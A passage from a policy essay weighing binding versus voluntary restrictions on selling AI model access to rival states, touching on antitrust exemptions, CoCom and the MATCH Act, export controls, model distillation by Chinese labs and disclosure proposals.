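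An antitrust exemption for AI companies has become politically harder to obtain since the summer. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By September Hawley was saying that "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether co-operation between AI companies fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies. ProMarket reports that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and asked for views on a replacement in February 2026.

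### An agreement among supplier states

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept common lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. They worked through a committee called CoCom, which had no treaty behind it and relied on each government to punish its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. Japan prosecuted the company, and in 1988 the US Congress banned imports from it for three years. CoCom therefore had some force, though much of it came from Washington. Its members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is non-binding and includes Russia.

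The closest current American proposal is the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align with American controls on chip-making equipment. In July 2026 senators were preparing to add it to the defence bill. The Act concerns hardware. Access to models would be harder to restrict by agreement because China is one of the main suppliers. If the United States, Britain, France and Japan all told their providers to refuse the Singapore company, it could run Alibaba's Qwen instead.

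An agreement to withhold AI from a smaller country might work better. China has voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea, so a common rule against supplying AI to that country is conceivable. China would then have to control the release of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone in North Korea with enough chips can run.

### Objections to binding rules

Country-wide bans harm people who have no say in what their government does, including those who oppose it. Iranian dissidents may need translation and writing help more than an Iranian ministry does. Legislators can limit this harm by exempting individuals, as the EU did with business software, or by allowing communication tools, as the US Treasury does for Iran. Verification creates a less obvious danger, because a provider that demands passports holds records that somebody might steal or a court might demand. Closing the relay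 servers that distillers use would also shut out people in China who have no other way to reach a foreign model. Checking only companies would protect individuals, but would leave a loophole that Chinese companies already exploit by paying for employees' personal accounts.

The June order is good evidence for those who fear arbitrary use of government power. An executive order of 2 June disclaimed any intention of requiring licences for new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing regime that nobody enacted, and says experts across the political spectrum agree. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to override any restriction on a model. Access to the courts would require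 legislation, because the 2018 export control statute exempts most licensing decisions from the usual judicial review. There is still a case for a licence, but Congress should write the procedure before an agency needs it in an emergency.

Critics also warn that restrictions encourage customers to find substitutes. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the American start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to China's DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify were also using Chinese models. But Lindy moved because of cost, and the other two were also trying to save money, so all three would probably have used Chinese models without the June order. The objection is stronger for customers in friendly countries, who lost access to Anthropic's newest models through no fault of their own. China had been building its own models for years before the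 restrictions, and a ban now would add little to its motive.

Open-weight models limit what any rule could achieve, since no penalty on American providers can withdraw a file that people have already downloaded. A rule could still slow the release of the next model if distillation matters as much as American officials believe. Meserole testified that copying had helped cut the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable in developing Kimi K3, even though Anthropic already refused Chinese customers. Both men had reasons to stress the threat, and the figures do not show how much of the narrowing came from copying. If half of it did, a binding rule could be expected to delay the next model by a few months at most.

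The administration has been considering a milder response to Chinese open-weight models. American companies that use them, such as Airbnb, would have to say so on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. The aim is to embarrass companies out of using the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The requirement would put pressure on American companies but would not stop a laboratory in Russia from downloading the same models.

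### The case for keeping pledges voluntary

Companies have sometimes restricted sales more than governments were willing to. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes customers whom American law still allows, and Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia when the law banned only some. Once a statute sets a minimum, companies may do no more than it requires. Providers also see misuse before officials do and can change a policy in a day, while Congress has spent well over a year on the Remote Access Security Act.

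Washington has so far mostly preferred to co-operate with AI developers. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and a 2026 executive order asks companies to allow a voluntary 30-day review before they release new frontier models. A bipartisan House bill from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would help small providers that have no security team, but companies could legally ignore it.

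The case for voluntary pledges is persuasive where refusing a customer serves the provider's own interests. Even without a law, a company will close an account that is copying its model. The case is much weaker where a rival gains by accepting the customer, as Microsoft does with ByteDance. An unwritten threat of another order like the one in June might deter rivals, but their restraint would not really be voluntary.

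Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause its AI development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an essay quoted by Lawfare. A provider could make the same kind of promise about customers and refuse Chinese-owned companies for as long as its main rivals did. It would then not have to fear being the only one to lose the business. But the promise would look very much like an agreement between competitors, and nobody could rely on it until an outsider had the right to inspect the customer lists.
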